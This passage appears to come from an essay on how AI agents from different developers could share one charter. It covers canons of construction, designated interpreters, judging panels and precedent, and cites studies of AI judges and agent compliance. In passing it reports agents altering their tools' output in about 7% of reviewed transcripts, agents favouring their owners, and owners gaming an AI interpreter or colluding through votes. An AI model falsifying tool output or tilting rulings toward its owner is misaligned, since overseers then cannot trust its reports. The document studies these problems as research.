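The hospital's agent still needs a decision tonight, and any decision picks a reading, at least for that booking. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often choose one interpretation to be useful, but they object to choices that nobody can see or contest. A group could act on the majority's verdict and record the six-to-four split, along with the reading each agent relied on. The founders could then see how the agents had come to interpret their word, and change it if they disliked the result.

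## Canons of construction as shared instructions for reading

The founders could tell all ten agents in advance how to read the charter, instead of waiting to see which reading of "disproportionate" wins. Courts already use such instructions, called canons of construction. These are general maxims for choosing between possible readings of a text, for example that every word should have some effect. Brannon describes canons as default assumptions about how legislators express themselves, which a judge can set aside when the reasons behind them don't hold in a particular case. Canons aren't specific to compute or hospitals, so the founders can adopt them before anyone knows which bookings will cause trouble.

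### Canons about language and canons about outcomes

Semantic canons concern language. One of them, the rule of the last antecedent, attaches a qualifying phrase to the nearest thing it could qualify. The US Supreme Court illustrated it with the example of parents who leave their teenage son alone for a weekend and forbid him to throw a party "or engage in any other activity that damages the house". If he throws a party and nothing breaks, he has still disobeyed them, because the phrase about damage applies only to "any other activity".

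Substantive canons favour an outcome. American courts, for example, avoid readings that would raise serious doubts about whether a statute is constitutional, if another reading is fairly possible. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman had put toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and door knob of a friend who was pregnant by the woman's husband. A federal statute made it a crime to use "any chemical weapon", and its wording could have covered this. The Court read the statute more narrowly, because punishing purely local crimes is normally a matter for the states.

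When different AI agents read the same charter, a semantic canon helps only if it leads them to the same meaning. A substantive canon can lead them to the same verdict even if they still disagree about the meaning, as long as they all accept that the case is doubtful and that doubt favours, say, the agent that made the booking.

### Four canons and the compute clause

The most familiar canon gives words their ordinary meaning. Brannon quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that someone who asks whether you use a cane wants to know whether you walk with one, not whether you display your grandfather's walking stick in the hall. By this test, an emergency is probably something sudden, which excludes the overdue schedule, but ordinary meaning doesn't settle how much is "disproportionate".

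Under the canon against surplusage, readers should give every word and clause some effect. If "emergency" covered any important job that is running late, most agents could claim one on most days and the prohibition would hardly ever apply. This canon therefore also favours reading "emergency" as sudden danger. At first sight, it also favours measuring "disproportionate" against equal shares rather than need. An agent in an emergency usually needs more compute, so if shares followed need, it would already be entitled to more and the exception would add nothing.

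This argument doesn't rule out the need reading, though. Suppose that the ten agents' jobs together require 150% of the budget, and that the hospital's job requires 45%. The hospital has 30% of the work, so its proportionate share is 30% of the budget, which isn't enough to finish. The exception would let it take the full 45%. The exception has a use under both readings, so the canon gives no reason to prefer either one.

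Under a third canon, readers interpret exceptions narrowly. This would exclude the slow emergency more directly than the first two, but lawyers disagree about whether the canon exists. According to Brannon, the legal scholars William Eskridge and Philip Frickey include it in their list of canons, while Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner, in their treatise *Reading Law* (2012), call it a "false notion". An agent that has learned from both sources could apply the canon or reject it unless the charter settles the point.

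Under the fourth canon, an agent chooses the permissible reading that best serves the text's purpose. Suppose the other nine agents want 80% of the budget, everyone has agreed to measure shares by head count, and wards will have no nurses without the new schedule. Under the first three canons (if the third counts as a canon), the 30% booking is a breach. The fourth probably allows it, because an exception for emergencies presumably exists to prevent serious harm, even if the harm develops slowly.

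### Thrust and parry

The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn thought such conflicts were normal. In *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision and the Rules or Canons* (1950), he claimed that there are "two opposing canons on almost every point" and supplied a table pairing each "thrust" with a "parry". The first thrust is that a statute cannot go beyond its text. Its parry is that a court may go beyond the text to carry out the statute's purpose.

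Llewellyn thought lawyers needed both columns because courtroom convention required them to argue as if a statute could have only one correct meaning. In his view, judges actually chose among several correct answers, guided by their court's traditions, their own temperaments and their sense of the situation. He estimated that in about six appeals out of ten this sense was so clear that arranging the authorities to fit it took almost no effort. If he is right, canons seem to work in court because judges already have much else in common, which ten agents from different builders may not.

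Llewellyn's critics reply that in many of his pairs, the thrust gives a general rule and the parry gives its exception. This is true of his fourth pair, which says that a legislature that copies another state's statute also adopts that state's interpretation of it, unless, among other things, the other state's decisions are badly reasoned. The first pair is harder to read this way, because its parry doesn't limit the cases in which purpose may override text. Sinclair (2006), in *Llewellyn's "Dueling Canons"*, checked the cases Llewellyn cited and found that some only partly supported the canons they were cited for.

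Some conflicts between canons are real, however. In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), a sentencing law listed three kinds of sexual offence and ended with the words "involving a minor or ward". The majority applied the rule of the last antecedent and read those words as applying only to the third offence. The dissent relied on another recognised canon, under which a phrase at the end of a list of parallel terms can apply to all of them.

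Ranking the canons is one remedy, but agents can still disagree about when a text is unclear. Suppose a charter requires agents to start with ordinary meaning and consider purpose only if the words leave the case open. The freight company's agent might think "emergency" plainly excludes an overdue schedule and stop there. The hospital's agent might think the word is unclear when wards have no nurses, turn to purpose and approve the booking. Both would have followed the ranking. Judges disagree about this too. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the justices split over whether a gun law was ambiguous enough to trigger the canon that resolves doubt in a defendant's favour.

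Alternatively, founders can write the method of interpretation into the charter as a convention. Eskridge and Frickey, whom Brannon quotes, compare canons to the rule about driving on the right, where choosing one side and sticking to it often matters more than choosing the best side. Founders are better placed to set one convention than American courts, whose judges bring their own theories of interpretation. A clause might read "Words have their everyday meaning, and exceptions are narrow." Researchers can test whether such a clause would bring different models' readings closer together.

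### Twelve strategies, five models

He and colleagues tested it on the five open models whose verdicts on Anthropic's principles had differed so much. They wrote twelve short instructions for reading a rule. Two were the narrow and broad instructions they had used to find the models' leanings, and the other ten adapted canons from *Reading Law*. "Surplus meaning" is the canon against surplusage, and "negative implication" treats a list as complete. "Omitted case" forbids stretching a rule to situations it doesn't address, and "harmonization" calls for reading the parts of a rule as compatible.

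The experiment used the five rules that had split the models most. Each model judged whether the replies in 5,000 conversations complied with each rule, once without any strategy and once with each of the twelve strategies. All five models received the same strategy at the same time, so any fall in entropy (the measure of how evenly their verdicts split) would mean that a shared instruction had brought their verdicts closer together.

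| Rule | No strategy | Lowest entropy | Highest entropy with a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (negative implication) | 0.79 (narrow) |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) | 0.71 (three strategies) |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (negative implication) | 0.67 (omitted case) |
| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (harmonization, broad) | 0.55 (negative implication) |
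| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 (harmonization) | 0.57 (consistent usage) |

Having no strategy gave the highest or nearly the highest entropy on every rule. Of the 60 combinations of rule and strategy, 55 had lower entropy than the same rule without a strategy, two tied and three were higher. No strategy was best on every rule. Negative implication produced the most agreement on two rules but the least of the twelve strategies on a third. Averaged over the five rules, entropy was 0.58 bits with narrow reading and 0.59 with broad reading, compared with 0.67 without a strategy. These results therefore give founders who care only about agreement little reason to choose between text and purpose.

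The five judges still split in at least 57% of conversations on the equality rule, since their entropy averaged 0.55 bits and a split panel of five produces at most 0.97. On that rule, Qwen2.5-32B gave nearly the same verdicts whichever strategy it received, so the large differences between strategies, and any convergence with Qwen, must have come almost entirely from the other four models.

Part of the gain may not come from the canons. The rule about humanity's benefit is a single short sentence with no repeated term, so "consistent usage", which gives a repeated word the same meaning throughout, has nothing to apply to. The rule also has no pair of general and specific instructions, so "specific over general" doesn't apply either. Yet entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.67 bits with the first strategy and to 0.71 with the second. Unlike the plain prompt, the prompts with a strategy also told the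 models that many rules contain ambiguities for the judge to resolve. That sentence, or the longer prompt, may have made the models' answers more alike. He and colleagues ran no control with the longer prompt and an irrelevant instruction. If these two strategies are treated as a rough control, surplus meaning still lowered entropy by a further 0.10 to 0.14 bits, to 0.57.

This is the closest available evidence on whether a shared canon would help under a shared charter, since different models received the same rule and the same instruction. But the models judged one rule at a time, had to answer without explaining their answers, and had no owner who wanted a particular answer. A high score also shows only that the models agreed, since five models that all misread a rule in the same way would have an entropy of zero.

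### When fewer strategies mean more disagreement

Limiting interpreters to some of the reasonable strategies can increase entropy, although He and colleagues argue that it can't, because the space of strategies is smaller. If ten strategies are available for the hospital's booking, and nine lead to "allowed" and one to "forbidden", the entropy is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or 0.47 bits. If the founders keep only one strategy for each verdict, the verdicts split evenly and the entropy rises to 1 bit.

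A weaker claim does hold. The average entropy of random subsets of the strategies can't exceed the entropy of the whole set, whatever the case and however many strategies are picked, because entropy is a concave function. For example, if the founders picked two of the ten strategies at random, they would include the odd one out 20% of the time, with an entropy of 1 bit, and otherwise have two that agree, with an entropy of zero. The average is 0.2 bits, compared with 0.47 for all ten.

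Rather than choose at random, founders are quite likely to write that agents should read the charter "according to its words and its purpose", which keeps both of the approaches that lawyers have disagreed about for decades. In an analysis of Qwen2.5-32B alone, He and colleagues found that narrow, broad and negative-implication readings were among those that most often gave conflicting verdicts. Permitting only one strategy avoids such conflicts, and it would bring the entropy to zero if the interpreters were perfectly obedient and otherwise identical. The three cases in which entropy rose show that real models can disagree more even when they all receive the same strategy.

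That could happen with the compute clause. Suppose five of the ten agents think it allows shares based on need, and the other five think its emergency exception covers slow emergencies. All ten approve the hospital's 30% share, but for different reasons. The founders then instruct every agent to read exceptions narrowly. The five that relied on the emergency exception now find a breach and the other five still don't, so the agents split evenly even though all of them followed the instruction.

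He and colleagues checked for such side effects by measuring how much a strategy reduced entropy in conversations where the models had disagreed, then comparing that with how much it added where they had been unanimous. On the rule about assumptions, the reduction was larger than the increase for most strategies. On the rule about humanity's benefit, this was true only of surplus meaning. The other strategies still lowered that rule's average entropy because the models had been unanimous in only 14% of its conversations.

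Most bookings under a charter will probably be uncontroversial, so a canon that helps with disputed cases could easily increase disagreement overall. Suppose a canon removes 0.2 bits of disagreement from each disputed case and adds 0.05 to each undisputed one. If 86% of cases are disputed, the canon is clearly worth having. If only 10% are, it removes an average of 0.02 bits per case and adds 0.045, so the group disagrees more than before. Testing a canon only on hard cases would miss this.

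### Whether a model can use a method it is given

A shared canon also depends on each model's ability to apply a method that isn't its own. Judges' methods can test this ability, because justices who hear the same case can reach opposite answers. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses 489 US Supreme Court cases from 2005 to 2025, each with exactly one majority opinion and one dissent. It describes a justice's outlook with fourteen questions, such as whether the justice goes by text or purpose and whether courts should defer to government. A model answered these questions for the justice's earlier opinions, and the answers made up the justice's profile.

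Ten models from 2026 then read the facts of 110 cases, with a yes-or-no legal question for each, and predicted the answer of an unnamed justice. Without a profile, a model cannot tell the author of the majority opinion from the dissenter, so it gives the same answer for both and is right about exactly one. The models were right on 91% of majority opinions and 9% of dissents, or 50% overall. With the profile, their accuracy fell to 83% on majority opinions but rose to 41% on dissents, or 62% overall.

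The profiles clearly carried some information, but even with a description of the dissenter's method, the models usually gave the majority's answer. This was worse than random guessing, which would have got half of the dissents right. The models seem to have been better at recognising a method than at using it. When they labelled opinions as textualist or purposivist, they agreed with law-trained annotators nearly as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

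The models may also have memorized these cases. Zheng and colleagues attribute the 91% mainly to recall, since always giving the more common answer would have matched the majority in only 57% of cases. Recall could make a model's grasp of method look worse than it is, because predicting a dissent requires going against the outcome the model recalls. It could also make that grasp look better, if the model guesses from the profile which justice it describes and recalls how that justice voted. Zheng and colleagues suggest using unfamiliar cases and invented profiles to separate memory from reasoning.

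Political leaning is a smaller concern. One of the fourteen questions asks whether the justice leans towards American conservatism or liberalism, but the profiles still raised accuracy by 10 points when the test left this question out.

The differences between models matter more to a mixed group. The profile raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's overall accuracy by 21 points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by less than 2. If an instruction to read narrowly had similarly uneven effects, one agent would adopt the method while another read as before, and two agents that used to agree might start to disagree. This is an inference from single models imitating judges, and a one-line canon is easier to follow than a fourteen-part profile.

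### Plain meaning and favouritism

Shared canons might still be worth having if they kept agents from favouring their owners. Katz's *Reducing Sympathy Bias* offers some support from research in people. It reports two preregistered experiments, one with 300 Americans from the general public and one with 339 legal practitioners in Israel. Each participant interpreted four unclear rules under one of three instructions: focus on the plain meaning, focus on what the legislature would have intended, or consider the most reasonable policy.

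One rule gave passengers $400 if the "commencement of flight" was at least eight hours late. The plane had left the terminal 7 hours and 55 minutes late and taken off 8 hours and 2 minutes late. Participants also read details that don't affect when a flight commences. Some read that the crew had been negligent and that the passenger, who seldom complained, had suffered badly. Others read about extreme weather and a habitual complainer who had hardly been inconvenienced.

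Sympathy nevertheless changed the verdicts. Across the four cases, members of the public who considered intent sided with the sympathetic person 22 percentage points more often than with the unsympathetic one. The gap was 26 points for those who considered policy and close to zero (−1.5 points) for those who considered plain meaning. The practitioners showed a significant bias in only two of the cases, where the gap was 9 points for plain meaning, 25 for intent and 28 for policy. Few practitioners mentioned the irrelevant facts when they explained their decisions, which suggests that most didn't notice the influence.

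However, the plain-meaning instruction didn't make participants agree more. As a group, they didn't rate the rule as clearer under that instruction than under the others in any of the four cases. Their verdicts were also mostly less predictable under it, according to a score based on how much the verdicts varied. Katz thinks the instruction works by focusing attention on a single source. A plain-meaning canon could therefore make readings of a charter fairer without making them more uniform.

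The hospital's agent might not respond as Katz's participants did. The agent favours the hospital because of its instructions, while the participants had only a feeling about a stranger. The participants also had to guess what the legislators intended and what policy they were pursuing, and a charter with a stated purpose would leave less room for guessing. Katz's rules were unclear by accident, and Katz leaves open whether the effect extends to words that drafters choose for their vagueness, such as "reasonable" or "disproportionate". Founders could find out how the agent responds by running the party-swapping test for bad faith with and without the canon.

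### What a shared canon can settle

A canon is most likely to work when the possible readings are few and known, and the agents only need to be told which to take. For example, ordinary meaning, surplusage and the narrow reading of exceptions all exclude the overdue schedule from "emergency", and the agents would probably all understand an instruction to read exceptions narrowly. But none of the four canons supplies the measure missing from "disproportionate".

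The best strategy varied from rule to rule, so founders would have to choose a canon for each clause by testing several on their own agents, with easy bookings among the test cases. But if they do that much work for "emergency", they might as well define the word. A general canon is more useful for clauses and cases nobody has thought about yet, and founders can't know in advance whether it will help with those.

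A substantive canon requires less agreement among the agents. The charter could provide that a booking stands unless at least eight of the ten agents find a breach. The agents would not have to agree on what "disproportionate" means or on whether the clause is unclear, because the vote count would determine whether there is doubt. Under this rule, the hospital's 30% booking would probably stand and a 95% booking on a busy day would not. But any three agents can create doubt by voting against a breach, so three owners who all want large bookings could protect one another every time.

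## A designated interpreter and its rulings

A voting threshold doesn't clarify what "disproportionate" means. The founders could instead appoint a person, a model or a panel as interpreter, with final authority over what the charter means. The ten agents would then ask the interpreter whether the hospital's 30% booking stands, or look up its earlier rulings, rather than each deciding for themselves.

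### The case for a last word

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument for a designated interpreter in *Leviathan* (1651). When people disagree about a calculation, each can be sure of their own reasoning, and there is no natural standard of correct reasoning to settle the dispute. They have to choose an arbitrator and accept the result, or they will come to blows or never settle the matter. Hobbes thought that every law needs interpretation and that only people appointed by the sovereign may provide it. Otherwise a crafty interpreter could give the law a meaning the sovereign never intended and in effect become the legislator.

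Schauer developed a modern version with another American law professor, Larry Alexander. In *Defending Judicial Supremacy* (2000), they argue that a central function of law is to settle what people ought to do. People have reason to obey a constitution even where they disagree with it, because an imperfect settlement is usually better than none. For the same reason, when people disagree about what the constitution means, they have grounds to accept the Supreme Court's reading, even if they think it is mistaken.

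Alexander and Schauer compare the errors people make by treating a settlement as conclusive with the errors they would make by following their own judgement each time, without claiming that the Court is always right. Suppose the ten agents dispute 100 bookings a year and the interpreter gets 20 of them wrong. If the agents judged their own bookings instead, together they might wrongly excuse themselves in 30. Deferring to the interpreter would produce fewer errors, even though an agent would sometimes have been right where the interpreter was wrong.

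The duty to defer has limits. Alexander (2026), in *A Wonderful Professional Relationship Surpassed Only by a Personal One*, discusses Abraham Lincoln's refusal to accept *Dred Scott*, the 1857 ruling that excluded Black people from citizenship. Alexander and Schauer thought that the Court could be right to demand obedience from Lincoln while Lincoln was right to refuse. Similarly, if the hospital's owner believed that a ruling would lead to patients' deaths, ignoring it might be justified. The charter might still have to penalise the hospital, because excusing every sincere refusal would return the group to ten readings.

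### Whether the interpreter becomes the lawgiver

Benjamin Hoadly, the Bishop of Bangor, drew the opposite lesson from Hobbes's worry. In a 1717 sermon before the king, he said that whoever has absolute authority to interpret a law is the true lawgiver, not the person who first wrote it. The encyclopedia entry *Hoadly, Benjamin* explains that his target was the authority of the church. He argued that Christ was the only lawgiver, so nobody else had the right to make new laws for Christ's subjects or interpret the old ones.

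The compute clause shows why this objection is serious. If an interpreter ruled for need, the founders who wanted that reading would get what they failed to win in the negotiations over "disproportionate", without anyone amending the charter.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raises a related objection about legitimacy, aimed mainly at courts that strike down legislation. Citizens disagree about rights reasonably and in good faith, and an elected legislature gives each of them a roughly equal say. A court gives the decision to a few unelected judges. When they disagree, they also decide by majority vote, so the court has only reduced the number of voters. The owners of the ten agents could ask why a single interpreter should decide a question on which they could all vote.

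Alexander and Schauer's argument doesn't fully answer this, because it supports having some final decision-maker but not any particular one. A vote of the owners would also settle the matter. They believed the Supreme Court was best placed for the role, and Alexander recalls that they later admitted they had been wrong to present their position as needing no empirical support.

A charter can limit its interpreter's power by having it return hard questions to the people who wrote the rules. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, built a simulated society in which a language model acts as the court and may punish only what an existing law forbids. Cases that no law covers go to a separate legislative module, which can write a new rule. Under a charter, the interpreter might rule on "emergency" but send "disproportionate" back to the founders. The charter would then need a default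 for the hospital's booking, because the founders are unlikely to agree on a measure by tonight.

Hart thought that critics who equate the law with whatever the courts say confuse finality with infallibility. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagines a game whose players keep score themselves and then appoint an official scorer. The scorer's rulings are final, but the scoring rule hasn't changed and the scorer has a duty to apply it as well as possible, so players can still sensibly say that a ruling was wrong. In a game Hart calls "scorer's discretion", the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, so no ruling could be mistaken.

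Under Hart's distinction, an interpreter's ruling that allowed a 95% booking on a busy day would be final but bad. The group could tolerate a few such rulings. Hart thought that if a scorer made them often, the players would either stop accepting the scorer or end up playing a different game. Founders could watch for this by letting every agent record a dissent that has no effect on the case. A cluster of dissents over plain cases would be a reason to replace the interpreter.

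The distinction helps less with the hospital's 30%, where on Hart's view the rule leaves the answer open. The article *Hart on Judicial Discretion* notes that Hart described courts at the margin of rules as having a "creative" function, producing new rules. In such cases Hoadly is at least partly right, and it matters who the interpreter is.

### Rulings that need interpreting

Suppose the interpreter allows the hospital's booking and explains that an overdue task is an emergency if further delay would endanger people. The next day, the freight company's agent books 30% because a late route plan is holding up insulin for a pharmacy with two days' supply left. The agents have to decide what "endanger" means, and they may disagree about the ruling as much as they did about the charter. According to *Toward a Theory of Legal Interpretation*, authoritative interpreters are lawmakers, and others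 then have to interpret what they do.

Alexander and Schauer find the same regress in the choice of interpreter. They imagine a constitution that expressly makes the Supreme Court's interpretations binding on every official. Someone would still have to interpret that provision, and others could ask why they should accept that interpretation. No text can establish its own authority. Even the requirement of two witnesses for a treason conviction could in principle mean three, if the document were in a language just like English except that "two" meant three. They borrow Wittgenstein's question of how someone who sees an arrow on a sign knows to follow the point and not the tail.

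In their view, a shared understanding from outside the text stops the regress. People today accept the US Constitution as law and read it as ordinary English. This acceptance can even override clear wording. Courts have interpreted "another State" in the Eleventh Amendment to include a person's own state, and the rest of the Constitution has kept its authority.

Agents get some of this shared understanding from their training, since no current model will read "two" as three. They are less certain to accept the interpreter, because "The interpreter's rulings are final" is only one sentence in each agent's instructions, and its owner may have added others that conflict with it. But rulings under a charter, unlike those under most constitutions, can take effect automatically. If the scheduler cancels or confirms a booking as soon as it receives the ruling, the dispute ends whether or not the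 agents understand or accept the reasons.

The regress returns when agents use the ruling to decide later cases. Alexander and Schauer considered whether a Supreme Court decision binds only the parties, carries some weight with everyone else, or has the same force as the Constitution, and they chose the last. If rulings bind only the parties, the charter needs only the scheduler, but the freight company's booking requires a new ruling. If rulings have the force of the charter, one decision about the hospital can settle many bookings, but only if ten different agents read it the same way.

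Each ruling should still leave less to argue about. For example, whether a two-day supply of insulin endangers anyone is a narrower question than what "emergency" means. An interpreter, unlike a text, can also answer follow-up questions. So although the regress could in principle continue forever, it will probably stop once the remaining disputes are too rare or too minor to be worth another ruling.

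### Drafter, human, model or panel

It makes sense to ask a clause's drafters what it means when they had a definite meaning in mind. The drafters had none in mind when they chose "disproportionate", so asking one of them would give the view of only half the founders. A drafter who can see which owner will benefit from a ruling could also amend the charter while claiming only to interpret it.

*Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) nevertheless proposes keeping the interpreters close to the drafters. Each AI company would set up an internal court of perhaps five to seven full-time staff to rule on unclear parts of its model's constitution. Users would flag doubtful responses, software would pick out the cases worth hearing, and members of the public could submit arguments. The court would sit inside the company partly because its rulings would go into the model's training,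 which outsiders can't change. That reason doesn't apply to a charter for agents from several developers, because no developer can retrain the others' models. An outside court whose rulings every agent can look up would work just as well.

Human interpreters can answer for their decisions in a way that models can't, but they are slower. Ruan and Zhang's design lets agents write the working rules but reserves judging for humans, and any penalty goes to the human who owns the agent. Darmon and Reed count fewer than 250 rulings in five years from the Oversight Board, Meta's court-like body for content moderation, compared with hundreds of billions of moderation decisions. They also mention User Rights, a newer private body that reviews several thousand cases a year. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) describes a three-person panel with a 72-hour limit, which is quick for a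 court but too slow for a schedule due tonight. It could be easier to have a model rule immediately and humans hear appeals.

A single model would give all ten agents the same interpreter within seconds. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, supporters of using models in real courts argue that a model may come closer to most people's reading than a judge with a dictionary, leaves judges less room for discretion, and is cheap. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that the model's answer looks like a fact about language when it is partly a choice between values, and that it replaces the public reasoning that gives courts their legitimacy.

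A shared charter adds two more problems. The developer of the interpreting model could change what the charter means by updating the model, perhaps without knowing the charter exists. And an owner could run the same model privately, try fifty descriptions of its booking and submit the one that gets the ruling it wants.

A panel of different models would make this harder and might also be more accurate. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two in 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. But models that learned from similar text often make the same mistakes. If the three judges share a single judgment in half of all cases, the panel is only 80% accurate in that half, and its overall accuracy drops to 84.8%. Adding judges wouldn't help much, because a panel that shares a single judgment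 half the time can't exceed 90%, however large it is.

Panels can also contradict themselves. Here three judges consider the hospital's booking.

| Judge | Shares proportionate to | Emergency means | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Need | Sudden danger only | No breach |
| B | Head count | Slow emergencies too | No breach |
| C | Head count | Sudden danger only | Breach |
| Majority | Head count | Sudden danger only | No breach |

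Two of the three judges think shares go by head count, and two think an emergency must be sudden. Together those views make the booking a breach, yet two of the judges allow it. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. If the panel publishes only its verdict, the other agents may conclude that slow emergencies count, which most of the panel rejects. If rulings are meant to guide later bookings, the charter should probably have the panel vote on each question and derive the verdict from the answers.

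### What it means for a ruling to be right

An interpreter can be 80% accurate only if its cases have correct answers, and the hospital's booking may not have one. Hart and Dworkin disagreed about whether such cases do. But an answer can be right in a more modest sense if people agree on what the interpreter is trying to find. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study of how models interpret contracts, used an area of law where the agreed goal is to find the term the parties would have written, which made it possible to identify correct answers. The founders of a charter could likewise define a goal, for instance by asking the interpreter to predict how a majority of them would vote on the case.

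*JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark of legal judgment, scores rulings another way, without relying on one answer. It treats judgment as falling between rigid rule application and ungrounded discretion, and it scores models against three references written by lawyers. An interpreter could pass such a test by staying within the range of rulings that competent people would defend. Both verdicts on the hospital's 30% would probably pass.

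If the founders define no goal, the calculation for three judges doesn't apply. The panel's vote is then a fair way to choose a reading, but it isn't evidence that the reading is correct. The vote would be useful mainly for making the result depend less on one model's peculiarities.

### How reliable AI adjudicators are

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested how well automated judges tell whether an agent has followed a written policy. Customer-service agents for an airline and a shop handled 2,160 simulated requests under policies written in ordinary language, and four evaluators scored how they handled each request. The first compared the final database with an answer key. The second was a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, that read the conversation, and the third was the same model with the policy document added. The fourth was a simple program that checked whether the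 agent had changed the database when the task called for a change and left it unchanged otherwise.

Two people independently labelled 120 of the conversations, then resolved their disagreements to produce a reference. On policy compliance, the evaluators agreed with that reference at most 67.2% of the time, after weighting to represent all 2,160 conversations. Always answering "compliant" would have scored 68.8%. Given the margin of error, no evaluator was detectably better or worse than that fixed answer. Adding the policy document barely changed the model's score.

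The two people also found compliance hard to judge. At first they agreed on 65% of the conversations. They then met, decided to judge compliance by the final outcome and ignore missteps the agent had corrected, and relabelled everything. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa was only 0.306. Both people now answered "compliant" more often, so chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement. They agreed on 84% of the conversations when judging whether the agent had handled the request correctly. One was Im and the other worked for the same organisation, so outsiders might have agreed even less.

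The model judge was lenient. In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent made a change that the policy didn't allow, such as cancelling a reservation that should have stood. GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11, with or without the policy. The strongest judge model that Im tried still passed six. When given the policy, it caught all 11 but failed most of the conversations that people had labelled correct. The simple program caught all 11 without calling a model, but someone had to specify in advance whether each task required a change, and nobody could write such a specification for "disproportionate".

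A panel of judges doesn't fix this kind of weakness. The strongest judge caught five of the 11 forbidden changes, or 45%. Three judges with that success rate and independent errors would catch 43% by majority vote, because majority voting amplifies whatever each judge is more likely to do. Voting improves accuracy only on the kinds of cases that each judge gets right more than half the time.

Consistency isn't evidence of accuracy either. Im's model judge gave the same verdict on 98.2% of conversations when it judged them twice, but matched the database answer key on only 56.2%. Purushothama and colleagues, who tested models on insurance disputes, compare some of them to stopped clocks because they gave the same answer to most questions whatever the facts. An interpreter that always answered "no breach" would be perfectly predictable and would settle every dispute, as Hobbes wanted, but the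 compute clause would never be enforced.

This evidence is a limited guide to how a charter's interpreter would perform. Im's main judge was a small model from 2025, and the policies were for customer service. The judges reviewed finished conversations and didn't issue rulings that other agents had to follow. Newer models did far better in the earlier test, where recorded facts determined the answer, so they are more promising for finding out what happened than for choosing between readings.

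*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) takes that division further. It proposes that the company behind an agent promise that the agent will follow certain rules and put down a deposit. A user who suspects a violation can ask an independent verifier to check the records, and receives a payment if the claim succeeds. The verifier rules only on promises that a program can check, such as never sending money to a particular account. The scheme excludes a rule against sending money to people the user dislikes because that rule requires interpretation.

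Even with questions of interpretation excluded, the verifier found a violation in only 63.6% of the runs that contained one. The rate rose to 79.8% when the agents recorded permissions and sensitive actions in a structured form, so much of the difficulty was in the records. Hua and colleagues don't accept an agent's own account as evidence, citing an investigation by METR and Redwood Research in which agents had altered their tools' output in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. A charter's interpreter should likewise take the size and time of a booking from the scheduler's log, not from the hospital's agent. Hua and colleagues also rule against a company that fails to hand over its records within three days, which would be a sensible default for a charter.

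### Following earlier rulings

An interpreter that decides every case afresh may contradict itself. If each judge the founders might appoint would allow the hospital's booking with probability 0.6, two judges would reach the same verdict only 52% of the time, and two panels of three only 54%. A rule of precedent, under which like cases follow the earlier ruling, would make the verdicts match whenever the later judge recognises that the cases are alike.

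Hobbes rejected precedent, holding that a judge's mistake did not become law for other judges, or even for the same judge in a later case. Alexander and Schauer give earlier decisions substantial weight but allow the Supreme Court to overrule them, as long as it has a better reason than believing they were wrong. A charter needs a similar exception, because the interpreter will make its first rulings when it has seen the fewest cases.

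Ruan proposes interpretive arbitrators for agents, with appeals to humans and a searchable registry of rulings that would serve as "machine case law". In a worked example, an agent blocks a €340,000 payment to a Brazilian commodities trader because of an unfavourable news report from 2023. The rule requires the agent to refer any such report from the last 36 months. The trader objects that the problem has since been fixed. Three human panellists find that the agent applied the rule correctly but that the rule is too strict, so they approve the payment and recommend an exception. The ruling then goes into the registry for later panels.

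This invented case shows how easily interpretation turns into lawmaking. The panel set the 36-month rule aside rather than finding a new meaning in it. Until the amendment takes effect, another agent in the same situation could follow the rule, which the panel said the first agent had applied correctly, or follow the outcome and let the payment through. Ruan's registry avoids this conflict because it is mainly for panels, but every similar payment then has to go to a panel.

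Precedents can also be too narrow. According to Darmon and Reed, the Oversight Board's rulings had little effect because they applied only to identical content in a parallel context. Darmon and Reed want rulings on AI constitutions to apply much more broadly. Models would train on the court's written reasons so that they could learn the principle behind each ruling, and they could also consult the rulings directly. Caputo similarly compares precedent to training data, describing both as guidance from the past. For a charter that covers several developers' models, consulting the rulings is the realistic option.

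Chen and Zhang (2023) tested an early version of this approach in *Case Law Grounding*. For each new case, their system retrieves the 15 past cases with the most similar descriptions. A person or a model marks each one as a precedent or not applicable, and the system derives the decision from the outcomes of the precedents. They compared this with giving the decision-maker written guidelines. The tasks were deciding which comments to remove in three Reddit communities and rating how toxic posts seemed to two groups of people. The correct answers were the decisions each community or group had actually made.

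In four of the five groups, decisions based on precedent matched the group's own decisions more often. The gain was 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points for people and 20.8 to 32.9 points for language models. The difference was not significant in the fifth group, a community that judges whether people behaved badly in personal disputes. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators tolerate unclear cases, so there was less for precedents to clarify.

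The gain depended on treating the precedents as binding. After reviewing the past cases, the people in the study also made a final decision without having to follow them. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions based on the guidelines. So giving the ten agents a file of past rulings as examples might achieve little, and a charter would do better to have software derive the verdict from the rulings each agent marks as relevant. Chen and Zhang tested the non-binding version only on people, because the 15 cases together were too long for the models they used, though current models can read far more.

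This is the most encouraging result for precedent among agents, but it measures agreement with a community's past practice, not agreement between different models. It also relies on past decisions, which a new charter lacks. The founders could create some by deciding a few dozen invented bookings before the agents start work, which might be easier than agreeing on a definition.

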